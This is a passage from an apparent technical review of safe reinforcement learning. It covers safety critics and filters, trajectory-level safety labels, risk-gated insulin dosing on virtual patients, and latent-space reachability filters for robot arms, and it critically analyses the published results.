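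The experiments compared SQRL with ordinary training and four earlier safe-learning methods, including Geibel and Wysotzki's approach of adding a risk estimate to the reward. All the methods had the same pre-training. On the new tasks, the point fell into the lava in about 1 per cent of runs with SQRL. The walking robot fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning with SQRL, and roughly three times as often with ordinary training. SQRL also dropped the cube least often, but ordinary training was more successful at turning it.

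In the lava world, the threshold controlled how much risk the agent took. At ε = 0.05, the agent walked around the pits, and at ε = 0.2 it crossed between them.

These failure rates count only failures on the new task, not the falls during pre-training from which the critic learned. The new tasks were also similar to the old ones. The accompanying proof assumes that the pre-training data cover every state and action that the agent will meet later, that the critic is exact, and that the agent can always avoid an immediate failure. It also rules out small risks by assuming that an action's probability of leading to a given failure state is either zero or more than ε.

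Even under these assumptions, the proof limits only the discounted probability of failure. With γ = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, a robot with a constant 4.7 per cent chance of falling at each step would meet that limit but fall after about 21 steps on average.

### States that are already lost

Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, address both the discount and the circularity. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a failure but no sequence of actions can prevent one, like the car 24 m from the wall. Their safety agent earns up to one point for every step outside the unsafe region, with more points the farther away it is. If it enters the region at step t, it receives

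−1 / (γᵗ(1 − γ))

The factor γᵗ cancels the discount. With γ = 0.9, a crash at step 20 brings a penalty of about 82, which discounting reduces to 10. Since the agent can earn at most 8.8 points in the 20 steps before the crash, its total is negative. A fixed penalty of 10 would shrink to 1.2, so the total could reach 7.6 and wrongly indicate that the car was safe. If the values are exact, safe states therefore score above zero and irrecoverable states score below zero, however far away the crash is.

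The score also assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible from the next step on, regardless of its task policy. The filter makes this assumption true by executing the safest available action whenever the proposed one scores too low. The critic therefore no longer depends on the task policy, so designers can use one filter with many policies.

The penalty grows very fast, though, reaching about 376,000 at step 100 when γ = 0.9. Sue and colleagues limit the length of each run to keep it bounded.

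The filter was tested on a simulated car whose shortest path to the goal led through a forbidden circle. Without a constraint, the car earned an average return of 46.4 but completed 1.7 per cent of runs safely. With the filter, it earned 7.1 and every run was safe. Training with a penalty instead was just as safe but earned less: −2.1 with a fixed penalty and 2.8 with an adjustable one. The filter also worked with four policies that had not trained with it, including one that chose actions at random. Three of them had no violations, and the fourth had violations in 1.2 per cent of runs.

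However, the researchers had to search for the threshold in these tests, and it came out at about 67 instead of the theoretical value of zero, so the learned values differed noticeably from the exact ones. They had to raise it to 90 for a hardware test in which a soft silicone limb had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. The limb bends when electric current heats one of its four metal coils. The critic had trained in a simulator that was off by about 15 degrees on average. The limb stayed within the limit throughout a fixed sequence of movements, but the filter was very conservative. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect critic offers no guarantee, and that the robot may get stuck where the task and the filter conflict.

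### Caution where the critic is uncertain

A higher threshold of this kind makes the filter more cautious everywhere. Conservative safety critics similarly push cost estimates upwards to avoid missing dangers. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this harms learning because the policy improves by following the slope of the critic's estimates. If the estimates are equally high for every nearby action, the slope is close to zero and can't guide the policy towards safer actions.

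Their Uncertain Safety Critic raises its cost estimates more where they are more uncertain. For each recorded step, it calculates how strongly a small change in that example would alter the critic's parameters. A strong effect suggests that the critic was trained on few similar situations, so the estimate is raised more. The increase doubles if the predicted cost is above average. After each update, the program also picks the most uncertain steps and moves their estimates towards those of similar but less uncertain steps.

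Bethell and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks. Their critics predict accumulated cost, not the probability of failure. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the average cost:

| Task | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
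| CarButton2 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The new critic had a lower cost than the conservative critic on five tasks and a higher reward on four, though many of the differences are small relative to the variation in the results. The headline claim that violations fell by about 40 per cent matches the result on CarButton1, where the cost fell from 9.50 to 6.01. However, that comparison is with an agent that had no safety constraint, and both older critics had lower costs than the new one on that task. The clearer benefit of the new critic is a higher reward at a similar cost.

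A separate test on CarGoal2 supports the explanation about slopes. Compared with the true cost map, the standard critic's map of predicted cost had a slope error of 0.58, the conservative critic's had 1.95 and the new critic's had 0.10.

Designers can also scale the correction to the risk. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, describes a filter around a frozen robot policy. The filter allows an action if its predicted risk is low, looks for a similar but less risky action if the risk is moderate, and hands control to a separate recovery policy if the risk is high.

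In simulated mazes, the share of runs with a collision fell from 59 to 29 per cent in the medium maze and from 65 to 41 per cent in the large one. When a robot arm had to move an object past a wall, collision-free runs rose from 9 to 130 out of 150, and task success rose from 90 to 95 per cent. The thesis also reports that collisions in a reaching task fell from 70 per cent of runs to none. However, the average closest distance to an obstacle was 13.2 mm, which is below the thesis's 20 mm collision threshold for that task. These results are compatible only if the two distances were measured differently.

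### Finding the steps to blame

SQRL's label marks the state in which the failure happened. Sometimes an observer can only judge a run as a whole. For example, a passenger may find a drive too aggressive but be unable to say which moments made it so. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, give each run a single label, safe or unsafe. Their method, TraCeS, has to learn which steps made a run unsafe without knowing the cost of any step or the cost budget.

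The model writes the probability that a run is safe as a product with one factor per step:

P(safe) = p₀ × p₁ × p₂ × …

Each step's factor is the estimated probability that the run is still safe after the step, divided by the same estimate before the step. If the estimate is 0.98 after step 10 and 0.49 after step 11, step 11 has a factor of 0.5 and receives most of the blame, while a step with a factor of 1 receives none. During training, the program compares only the product of all the factors with the run's label, but it can still separate harmful steps from harmless ones because runs share some steps and not others.

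No factor can exceed 1, which builds in the assumption that good behaviour later in a run can't make up for an earlier violation. The factor for a step also depends on earlier steps, since a small violation matters more when the budget is nearly used up. A neural network therefore summarises the run so far, and the policy receives this summary along with the current state.

Low and Kumar require at least 90 per cent of runs to be safe. To fit this into standard constrained training, they take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

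E[ log p₀ + log p₁ + log p₂ + … ] ≥ log 0.9 = −0.105

By Jensen's inequality, a policy that meets this condition also meets the 90 per cent requirement if the model's probabilities are accurate. But the method then discounts the sum, which can undo the guarantee. Suppose γ is 0.99 and every run has a factor of 0.5 at step 200 and 1 everywhere else. The discounted sum is 0.99²⁰⁰ × log 0.5 = −0.093, so the policy passes even though half of its runs are unsafe.

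The TraCeS experiments used twelve simulated tasks with a hidden rule that a run became unsafe once it had more than 25 violations. The model was first trained on existing recordings until it was about 95 per cent accurate, then retrained as the policy changed. To reduce labelling, the program requested labels only for runs chosen according to how uncertain the model was.

One comparison method knew both the true costs and the budget. Another, RLSF, learned the costs from feedback on whole runs but knew the budget. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the average number of violations, for eight of the tasks:

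| Task | Costs and budget known | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6 / 21.5 | 41.9 / 1.6 | 43.2 / 16.2 |
| PointCircle2 | 41.7 / 29.1 | 39.9 / 2.6 | 41.1 / 19.8 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3 / 23.5 | 14.3 / 33.8 | 17.4 / 11.3 |
| CarCircle2 | 16.2 / 28.3 | 13.7 / 20.2 | 15.2 / 11.9 |
| Ant | 3,313 / 14.4 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 2.1 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
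| Hopper | 1,046 / 29.1 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 / 10.3 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

TraCeS averaged fewer than 25 violations on all twelve tasks, while the fully informed method exceeded 25 on three of these eight. TraCeS earned 1 to 21 per cent less reward than the informed method on seven of the eight. RLSF had more reward and fewer violations on HalfCheetah and Walker2d. An average below 25 doesn't show that 90 per cent of runs stayed within the budget, especially on Walker2d, where the average was 24.1.

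The method still needed between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled runs for each of these tasks. A script supplied the labels, so they took no human time and were never wrong. A person who spent a minute on each of 4,000 runs would need 67 hours and would make some mistakes.

Low and Kumar also checked which steps the model attributed failure to. It attributed little to long stretches without violations, and most to the few steps just after the total passed 25. This follows from the labels, which counted a run as unsafe only if it had more than 25 violations. But a designer who wants to know which behaviour is harmful would also need to see the earlier violations, which each added just as much to the total.

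### Whether filters lower performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, proves that a sufficiently permissive filter does not lower the performance that a safe agent can reach in the long run, even though the filter takes options away from the agent. Krasowski's city-driving agent, however, reached far fewer goals with its safety checks on.

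They require the probability of failure to be zero. Their safe set contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and an action is safe if it can lead only to states in this set. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.

The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Whatever the agent proposes, it ends up taking a safe action, and it can still take any safe action because the filter lets these through. The agent therefore has the same choices as one that considers only safe policies, so the best return it can achieve is the same. The filtered environment is itself a Markov decision process, so a learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges here.

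The comparison is with the best safe policy, not the best policy overall. In the two-route example, if the robot must never enter the danger zone, a perfect filter blocks Route A, and the robot earns 9 on Route B instead of 10 on Route A. Every safe policy loses that point, so the loss is due to the safety requirement. If a poor filter also blocked Route B because somebody might walk into the corridor, the robot would earn nothing, and the filter would have caused that further loss. Krasowski's junction check, which doesn't account for right of way, causes some loss of this kind.

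The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every run starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics and the definition of failure stay fixed. It describes the limit of training but does not establish how long the agent takes to get there, or how much performance or safety is lost if the filter is slightly wrong. The effect of filter errors matters because learned critics make errors in both directions.

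Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast around a circle inside a square wall. One filter used a learned reachability value, an estimate of whether the car can still avoid failure if it takes the best available actions. This filter reduced violations but did not eliminate them. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by an attempt to stop, and accepted the action only if the car stopped safely. This second filter had no violations in five training runs on each task.

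With either filter, the car's final return was at least as high as with ordinary training or a standard constrained method. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter gave a clearly higher return than ordinary training. A filter can't raise the best possible return, so the unfiltered agent had probably not found its best policy. The filter may have helped by keeping the car away from crashes during training. The simulation-based filter had no violations, but this depends on a simulator that predicts the car's motion accurately and on a parked car being safe, which would not hold for a drone in flight.

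The result also applies only to policies trained with the filter in place. The agent doesn't need to know that the filter exists, but it has to experience the consequences of the filter's corrections. Frozen policies that get a filter only at deployment, like the ones in Chen and Nan's thesis, haven't learned from those consequences. The robot may then oscillate at the edge of the safe set, which is the problem Jin and colleagues described.

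## Insulin dosing and the risk of low blood sugar

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar, so they have to inject it or wear a pump that delivers it. The pump supplies a slow background flow and adds larger single doses, called boluses, around meals or when glucose is high. An automated controller chooses each bolus from the readings of a glucose sensor under the skin, and it can't take back a dose once the pump has delivered it. The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL (milligrams per decilitre).

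### Why dosing is difficult

The sensor measures the current glucose level but not the meal that the body is still digesting. A reading of 150 mg/dL may come just before a steep rise or in the middle of a fall, and the right dose differs between the two.

Insulin also takes several hours to act fully. Suppose one unit eventually lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. If glucose is 220 mg/dL, two units would eventually lower it to 140. Half an hour later the reading is still 210, so a controller that does not account for the first dose gives two more units, which would eventually bring glucose down to 60. Clinicians call overlapping doses like these insulin stacking.

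The controller can't simply err towards less insulin, because high glucose is harmful too. Low glucose is the more urgent danger, since it can make a person confused or unconscious within a short time, while moderately high glucose does most of its damage over years. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, score both with an established risk index:

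risk(G) = 10 × [1.509 × ((ln G)^1.084 − 5.381)]²

The index is zero at about 112 mg/dL and nearly 8 at both ends of the target range. Outside the range, it rises faster for low readings than for high ones. A reading of 54, which is 16 below the range, scores 18, about the same as a reading of 232, which is 52 above it.

### A predicted risk for each dose

Control theorists describe such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which the agent sees only part of the state. The standard solution is to keep a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible hidden state, and to plan over beliefs. This requires a model of the patient and the sensor, and a lot of computation.

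*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the belief with a narrower estimate of how likely each possible dose is to cause a safety violation soon. Every three minutes, the controller summarises the last 24 minutes in a few numbers, including the current glucose, its trend, the previous bolus and an estimate of the insulin still active. A learned predictor uses this summary, o, to assign a risk ρ(o, a) between 0 and 1 to each available dose, a.

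Five critics, trained on the same stored experience, each estimate the long-term value of every dose. The controller takes the highest estimate, Q⁺, and the lowest, Q⁻, and blends them according to the risk:

Q_gate = (1 − ρ) Q⁺ + ρ Q⁻

Suppose the critics' estimates for a large dose range from 4 to 10 and its risk is 0.2, while those for a smaller dose range from 8 to 9 and its risk is 0.05:

Large dose: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8

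Smaller dose: 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 8 = 8.95

The controller gives the smaller dose, although the large one has the higher optimistic value.

The formula is equivalent to Q⁺ − ρ(Q⁺ − Q⁻), so the gate lowers a dose's score by the risk times the disagreement among the critics. If all five critics valued a third dose at 9, its score would be 9 at any risk, and it would outscore the smaller dose even at a risk of 0.25. Two other parts of the method make up for this. During training, the program subtracts a multiple of the predicted risk from the reward, so the critics' values already include some penalty for risk. The controller also discards every dose whose risk exceeds a threshold, 0.25 by default, before it compares scores. The pessimistic value of any remaining dose therefore has a weight of at most 0.25.

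If no dose meets the threshold, the controller gives the one with the lowest predicted risk. When glucose is falling, this is usually no bolus, but insulin from earlier doses keeps acting, so the patient's state may already be irrecoverable, like that of the car 24 m from the wall.

Liu and colleagues justify the blend by proving that the true value probably lies between the critics' lowest and highest estimates. If each of five critics is equally likely to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five err in the same direction is 2 × (½)⁵, or about 6 per cent. Critics that learn from the same data are likely to share some errors, which makes the real figure higher.

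### Results on virtual patients

Liu and colleagues tested the controller in simglucose, an open-source version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has accepted. Simglucose includes ten virtual adults and ten virtual adolescents, and the results appear to cover all of them. Each controller trained on one patient for a simulated month and then treated the same patient for 14 days. Early in training, a rule-based teacher chose the doses to limit unsafe experiments.

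The comparison included a POMDP planner, a standard feedback controller (PID), a rule that doses for meals, and three learned controllers. Each cell gives the percentage of time in range, below 70 mg/dL and above 180 mg/dL:

| Controller | Adults | Adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated | 82.0 / 4.2 / 13.8 | 71.6 / 11.2 / 17.2 |
| PID | 80.4 / 9.7 / 10.0 | 66.6 / 20.3 / 13.1 |
| PPO | 77.3 / 2.2 / 20.5 | 65.7 / 13.8 / 20.5 |
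| Safe-PPO | 76.0 / 1.9 / 22.1 | 66.3 / 13.3 / 20.4 |
| Safe-DQN | 75.7 / 1.9 / 22.4 | 65.6 / 15.1 / 19.3 |
| POMDP planner | 74.4 / 11.6 / 14.0 | 56.9 / 10.0 / 33.1 |
| Meal rule | 58.4 / 26.3 / 15.3 | 54.8 / 21.3 / 24.0 |

The risk-gated controller had the most time in range in both groups. It beat PPO by 4.7 percentage points in adults and 5.9 in adolescents, and the POMDP planner by 7.6 and 14.7 points. It beat PID by only 1.6 points in adults, which could easily be chance with ten patients and standard deviations of 12 and 19 points.

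Adults had low glucose (below 70 mg/dL) for about an hour a day with the risk-gated controller, compared with about half an hour with PPO and slightly less with Safe-PPO and Safe-DQN. Those three controllers reduced low glucose by leaving glucose too high for longer. PPO has the better adult result if a designer counts a minute of low glucose as more than about 3.4 times as harmful as a minute of high glucose. In adolescents, the risk-gated controller led to less time with low glucose and less time with high glucose than those three controllers. The POMDP planner led to slightly less low glucose in adolescents than the risk-gated controller, but almost twice as much high glucose.

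Liu and colleagues also rank the controllers by their average position on the three measures, and their own controller comes first in both groups. This ranking weights low and high glucose equally, then counts both again through time in range, which is the share of the day spent in neither.

The controller needed 4.4 milliseconds per decision on a laptop, while the POMDP planner needed 61.9. Both are fast enough for a pump, where a decision is due every three minutes. The difference would matter for a large number of simulations or perhaps for a very weak processor.

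### How accurate the risk estimate is

The predictor's scores were almost identical to those Liu and colleagues later calculated from the actual glucose response, with a correlation of 0.998 and an average error of 0.0055. The later scores use the controller's risk formula, with the measured next reading in place of the predicted one. The test therefore shows that the predictor can forecast glucose three minutes ahead, which is fairly easy because glucose seldom changes much in that time. Liu and colleagues make clear that the later scores are not an independent clinical measure of danger.

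A score calculated after the event describes a known outcome, so a value such as 0.25 can't be the literal probability of low glucose. It works more like a position on a severity scale.

The predicted score and the later one fell on the same side of the threshold in 98.12 per cent of the 960 decisions in the 48-hour test, so they disagreed 18 times. The predicted score was above the threshold in 47.60 per cent of decisions and the later one in 49.27 per cent, which means that 17 of the disagreements were missed warnings, the dangerous kind of error, and one was a false alarm.

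These percentages also suggest that the controller often used its fallback. If they refer to the doses it actually gave, no dose passed the threshold in nearly half of all decisions, and the controller chose the dose with the lowest risk instead.

Small changes in the length of the history window or the number of critics made little difference. The threshold mattered more, because a higher one let through riskier doses and could substantially increase the time glucose spent below 70 mg/dL. None of these tests isolates the gate's effect, because the controller also has fixed rules that stop insulin when glucose is clearly low or falling. Some of the controller's safety may come from those rules.

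### The same method on a mobile robot

Liu and colleagues applied the method to two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, which also served to test TRAM. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the average cost:

| Method | Reach a goal | Drive in a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-gated | 5.39 / 36.9 | 10.86 / 106.5 |
| PPO | 11.37 / 109.9 | 25.15 / 278.5 |
| PPO with adjustable penalty | 8.14 / 90.3 | 23.11 / 264.6 |
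| Constrained policy optimisation | −0.12 / 25.7 | 4.23 / 61.3 |
| POMDP planner | −0.71 / 101.5 | 9.53 / 237.2 |

The risk-gated robot had the highest reward per unit of cost among the eleven methods on both tasks. Comparing methods by this ratio is equivalent to the parking comparison used earlier for TRAM. Running PPO in 34 per cent of episodes and leaving the robot parked in the rest would match the risk-gated robot's cost on the goal task but earn a reward of only 3.8. On the circle task the same mixture would earn 9.6, so the risk-gated robot's advantage there is small, particularly as its reward has a standard deviation of 6.75.

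Despite its good ratio, the risk-gated robot exceeded the usual cost budget of 25 on both tasks, by about half on the first and more than fourfold on the second.

As with TRAM, raising the penalty on predicted risk did not make the robot steadily safer. Weights between 0.05 and 0.20 gave some of the best compromises, but cost rose and fell as the weight increased from 0 to 1.

### Patients unlike the one in training

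Each of Liu's controllers treated the patient it had learned from. A manufacturer would want to train a controller once and give it to people whose bodies respond differently. Kwon and colleagues built a testbed for this case. It covers type 1 diabetes and type 2 diabetes with and without a pump, in children, adolescents and adults. Every five minutes, the agent can recommend a bolus, a meal or both. Patients differ in how sensitive they are to insulin and how fast they absorb food, but the agent can't observe either directly.

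The training reward accounts for delayed effects. A simple model forecasts the next two hours with and without the recommended action, and the agent's reward is the reduction in predicted risk. A cost limit also constrains the training.

Kwon and colleagues trained eight safe-learning algorithms on one patient from each group and tested them on the other nine for a simulated week. With seven of the eight, time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower on the unseen patients than on the training patient. With constrained policy optimisation (CPO), it fell from 87.3 to 76.7 per cent, a loss of two and a half hours a day, and the average risk index rose from 4.1 to 5.7. All seven had met the safety standard on the training patient, with more than 80 per cent of time in range and a risk index below 5, but none met it on the unseen patients. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed in training,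 with 37 per cent of time in range.

Results on the training patient predicted results on other patients poorly, though part of this gap may reflect how hard the patients are to treat. Time in range varied widely between patients even in the study by Liu and colleagues, where every patient had a separate controller. If the first patient in each group is easier to treat, any controller will look worse on the others. Training another controller on each unseen patient would show how much of the loss comes from the change of patient.

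### A filter that forecasts two hours

Kwon and colleagues then added a safety filter to the frozen policies. A neural network forecasts each patient's glucose for the next two hours. It combines several learned patterns of glucose change and sets their weights from the patient's recent data, so it adapts without retraining. The filter takes the policy's most probable boluses, pairs each with every possible meal size, and penalises combinations whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the filter recommends fast-acting carbohydrates and penalises all boluses.

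They compared it with a filter that follows fixed rules, modelled on commercial pumps. The rules stop insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, call for carbohydrates below 70, and demand a correction dose above 250 unless enough insulin is already active. These are the results for unseen patients with type 1 diabetes. Each cell gives the percentage of time in range, followed by the rates of low and high glucose, which Kwon and colleagues list as events and which don't bring the total to 100:

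| Algorithm | No filter | Fixed rules | Two-hour forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 81.7 / 12.4 / 0.3 | 82.7 / 1.8 / 7.1 | 86.9 / 5.5 / 0.2 |
| PPO with adjustable penalty | 78.7 / 13.3 / 2.0 | 73.2 / 3.5 / 14.2 | 85.8 / 4.0 / 2.4 |
| CRPO | 77.1 / 13.1 / 2.9 | 75.0 / 2.3 / 12.7 | 85.2 / 10.3 / 0.3 |
| PCPO | 34.6 / 7.6 / 36.7 | 34.3 / 4.0 / 39.1 | 34.9 / 6.2 / 36.9 |

The forecasting filter gave the most time in range in all four rows, but the fixed rules were better at preventing low glucose for all eight algorithms. The fixed rules also led to far more high glucose. For PPO, the average risk index rose from 5.5 without a filter to 9.4 with the fixed rules, and fell to 3.9 with the forecasting filter. A designer whose hazard model included only low blood sugar would therefore choose the fixed rules, which left these patients worse off overall.

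For type 2 diabetes with a pump, the forecast raised time in range by about 14 points for both PPO and CPO. Without a pump, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 11.8 points, and glucose became more variable for three algorithms. Kwon and colleagues think this is probably because the filter's rescue meals raise glucose sharply.

The filter hardly helped PCPO because it only adjusts the policy's action probabilities. At the mildest setting, a penalty divides the relative probability of an action by about 150. If the policy gives a dangerous dose a probability of 90 per cent and the only safe dose 10 per cent, the dangerous dose still has a 6 per cent chance after the penalty. A good policy seldom produces probabilities like these, but a bad one may do so at every step.

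The accompanying theorem concerns a stricter version that blocks the penalised doses. The filter's limit is 80 mg/dL, 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Suppose that, with probability 1 − α, the forecast is never more than 10 mg/dL too high during the two hours. Then a permitted dose keeps glucose at or above 70 for those two hours with at least the same probability. For example, if the lowest forecast is 82 and the error stays within that bound, the true minimum is at least 72.

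Kwon and colleagues chose the margin of 10 mg/dL because it was roughly twice the forecasting error in their main accuracy test, 4.4 mg/dL. On a separate set of unseen cases, the average absolute error for type 1 diabetes was 13 mg/dL in adults, 16 in adolescents and 30 in children. Adapting the forecast to the individual patient reduced these errors by only 2 to 4 per cent. Only forecasts that are too high can break the guarantee, but α is unlikely to be small when the average error exceeds the margin.

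The filter also stops checking forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small forecast errors in this range led to repeated and unnecessary carbohydrates. The patient then depends on the policy and a few fixed rules while glucose is low or close to it.

### Three minutes, two hours and longer

Liu and colleagues say only that their risk estimate covers a short horizon, but their theoretical analysis defines risk as the chance that the next reading is low. Suppose again that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, and for simplicity that it does so evenly over four hours. Two units given at 100 mg/dL would lower glucose to 99 by the next reading and to 20 after four hours. A risk estimate based only on the next reading would be nearly the same for this disastrous dose as for no dose.

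The controller can still avoid a delayed low, because the critics estimate rewards well beyond the next reading and the summary includes active insulin. If it does, the protection comes from the value estimates, which nobody has checked as closely as the risk score. The safety theorem doesn't cover delayed lows, because it limits the chance of a low only at the next reading, and there are 480 readings a day.

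A two-hour forecast catches many more lows, but still misses some. With the same insulin, two units given at 120 mg/dL would lower glucose to 80 after two hours and to 40 after four. The filter permits the dose because its forecast ends at 80. It would detect the problem at its next check, five minutes after the dose, but could no longer cancel the insulin. In the testbed, the agent can then recommend food, an option that Liu's controller lacks. The patient avoids the low by eating carbohydrates that a smaller dose would have made unnecessary.

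Extending the forecast to four or five hours would cover more of the insulin's action, but errors grow with the horizon, and the patient may well eat or exercise in the meantime. The alternative is to estimate total future harm, as safety critics do and as *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) does with predicted future cost. The designer then has to trust a learned total, which is harder to check than a glucose curve.

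### Limits of virtual patients

Each policy in the testbed trained on a single patient for 5 million steps, or about 47 years of continuous treatment, which is possible only in a simulator.

The simulated patients are unusually cooperative. Kwon and colleagues assume that patients follow every recommendation that passes the simulator's basic checks, and their agent knows the time and size of the next scheduled meal. Carbohydrate estimates have errors with a standard deviation of only 10 per cent. The controller in Liu's study isn't told about meals in advance, but they come at about the same four times every day, and a month of training may be enough to learn the routine. An unplanned dinner or an infection could be much harder to handle, and Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals and acute stress may invalidate the forecasts.

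These tests also favor the filter because the network that forecasts glucose was trained on the same simulator used for testing. Real patients may differ from the simulator's equations in ways that no choice of parameters can reproduce. The regulator's acceptance of the original simulator doesn't establish that the testbed represents real patients accurately, because Kwon and colleagues changed the physiology. For instance, they doubled the speed at which simulated patients with type 1 diabetes absorb carbohydrates.

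Researchers could check the forecasts against recorded sensor data from real patients without giving anyone a dose. Those recordings cover only the doses that patients took, so they can't show what would have happened after a different dose. To find that out, researchers need trials in which clinicians supervise the controller and can overrule it.

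## Robot hazards defined by examples and images

Robotics researchers have begun to define hazards through labelled images because some hazards are easy to recognise in a photo but hard to measure with sensors. The risk that a robot arm will spill an open bag of sweets, for example, depends on where the gripper holds the bag, how the bag folds, how fast the arm moves and how the sweets lie inside, where no camera can see them. Unlike low blood sugar, this risk can't be measured with a single sensor reading, but anyone can tell from a photo whether there are sweets on the table.

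When a robot arm spills the contents of a bag, the label marks the spill. A safety filter has to intervene earlier, before the robot reaches a state where it can no longer prevent the spill, for example before the arm jerks the bottom of the bag upwards. Control engineers use reachability analysis to find these irrecoverable states.

### The point of no return

Reachability analysis starts with a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative if the state s is a failure and positive otherwise. For an obstacle, the margin can be the distance to its edge. The safety value V(s) is the lowest margin the robot will meet from s onwards if it always takes the safest available action:

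V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that follows action a. If V(s) is negative, the robot has already failed or can no longer avoid failure.

Suppose the safest actions give margins of 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3. The equation keeps the minimum over time, so the value is −0.2, which indicates a failure. An ordinary return would add the margins to get 0.6, allowing good behaviour before and after the failure to compensate for it.

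*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a simulated car that must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. The car always drives at 1 m/s and can turn at no more than 1.25 radians per second, so its smallest turning radius, speed divided by turning rate, is 0.8 m.

If the car is heading straight for the centre of the obstacle and turns as hard as it can, it follows a circle around a point 0.8 m to its side. It misses the obstacle only if that point is at least 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 m from the obstacle's centre. By Pythagoras' theorem, the car must start turning when its distance from the centre is at least

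√(1.3² − 0.8²) = √1.05

or just under 1.03 m. At 0.9 m, the car is still 0.4 m from the edge, so its margin is positive, but its value is negative because it will hit the obstacle whatever it does.

Learning algorithms need a discounted version of the equation:

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), maxₐ V(s′) }

Discounting can make a distant failure look safe, as it did for safety critics. Suppose the margin is 1 before a failure and −1 afterwards. The value n steps before an unavoidable failure is 1 − 2γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, the value is positive seven or more steps before the failure, so a filter would let the robot continue. With γ = 0.9999, which Nakamura and colleagues used, the value is still negative 6,900 steps before the failure.

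### Reachability inside a world model

A computer can solve the car's equation on a grid because the car's state is just its position and heading. Nobody has the equations of motion for the bag of sweets, so Nakamura and colleagues use a world model instead, a neural network trained on recorded images and actions. The network compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action.

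Their latent safety filter gets its margin from an added failure classifier. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and training pushes the classifier's output above a small positive number for safe images and below the matching negative number for failures. For the bag of sweets, each of the 1,300 recordings needed only one label, marking the frame in which the spill began. The lead author labelled them all in about two and a half hours, or seven seconds each.

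The program then learns the value function and a fallback policy by simulating runs inside the world model. Each run starts from a real recorded image, because an arbitrary list of numbers might not correspond to any real situation. In the car experiment, the runs lasted 25 steps, or 1.25 seconds, because predictions become less reliable further ahead. The robot doesn't have to fail again during this stage, but the original recordings have to include failures.

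At deployment, the filter predicts the latent state that would follow the proposed action. If that state's value is above a threshold, the robot takes the action; otherwise, the fallback policy takes over. The threshold should be zero in theory, but Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.4 for simulated blocks and 0.3 for the real robot to allow for errors.

### A car, a stack of blocks and a bag of Skittles

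The car experiment tested how much safety the filter loses by working from images. The world model learned from 2,000 recordings of random driving. Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter's classifications with the exact grid solution and found an F1 score of 0.984. A learned filter given the car's true state and dynamics scored 0.987.

The F1 score combines the share of states classified as positive that are positive with the share of positive states that the classifier finds. "Positive" here means safe, and 78 per cent of the states are safe, so the score gives little weight to mistakes about unsafe states. With "unsafe" as the positive class, the same results give a score of about 0.95. The filter still did well on the more serious kind of error, classifying 1.4 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, compared with 5 per cent for the filter that knew the true state.

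The fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states from which an exact controller could avoid it, and the policy given the true state did so from 246.

In the second experiment, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not to knock them over. In one failed run, the classifier flagged only the last frame, at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen. The value function flagged step 14, when they began to tip.

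The task policy had trained with a penalty for toppling blocks. Nakamura and colleagues ran it without a filter, with the latent safety filter, and with an SQRL safety critic that used the same world model and failure classifier. These are the results of 50 runs for each method:

| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
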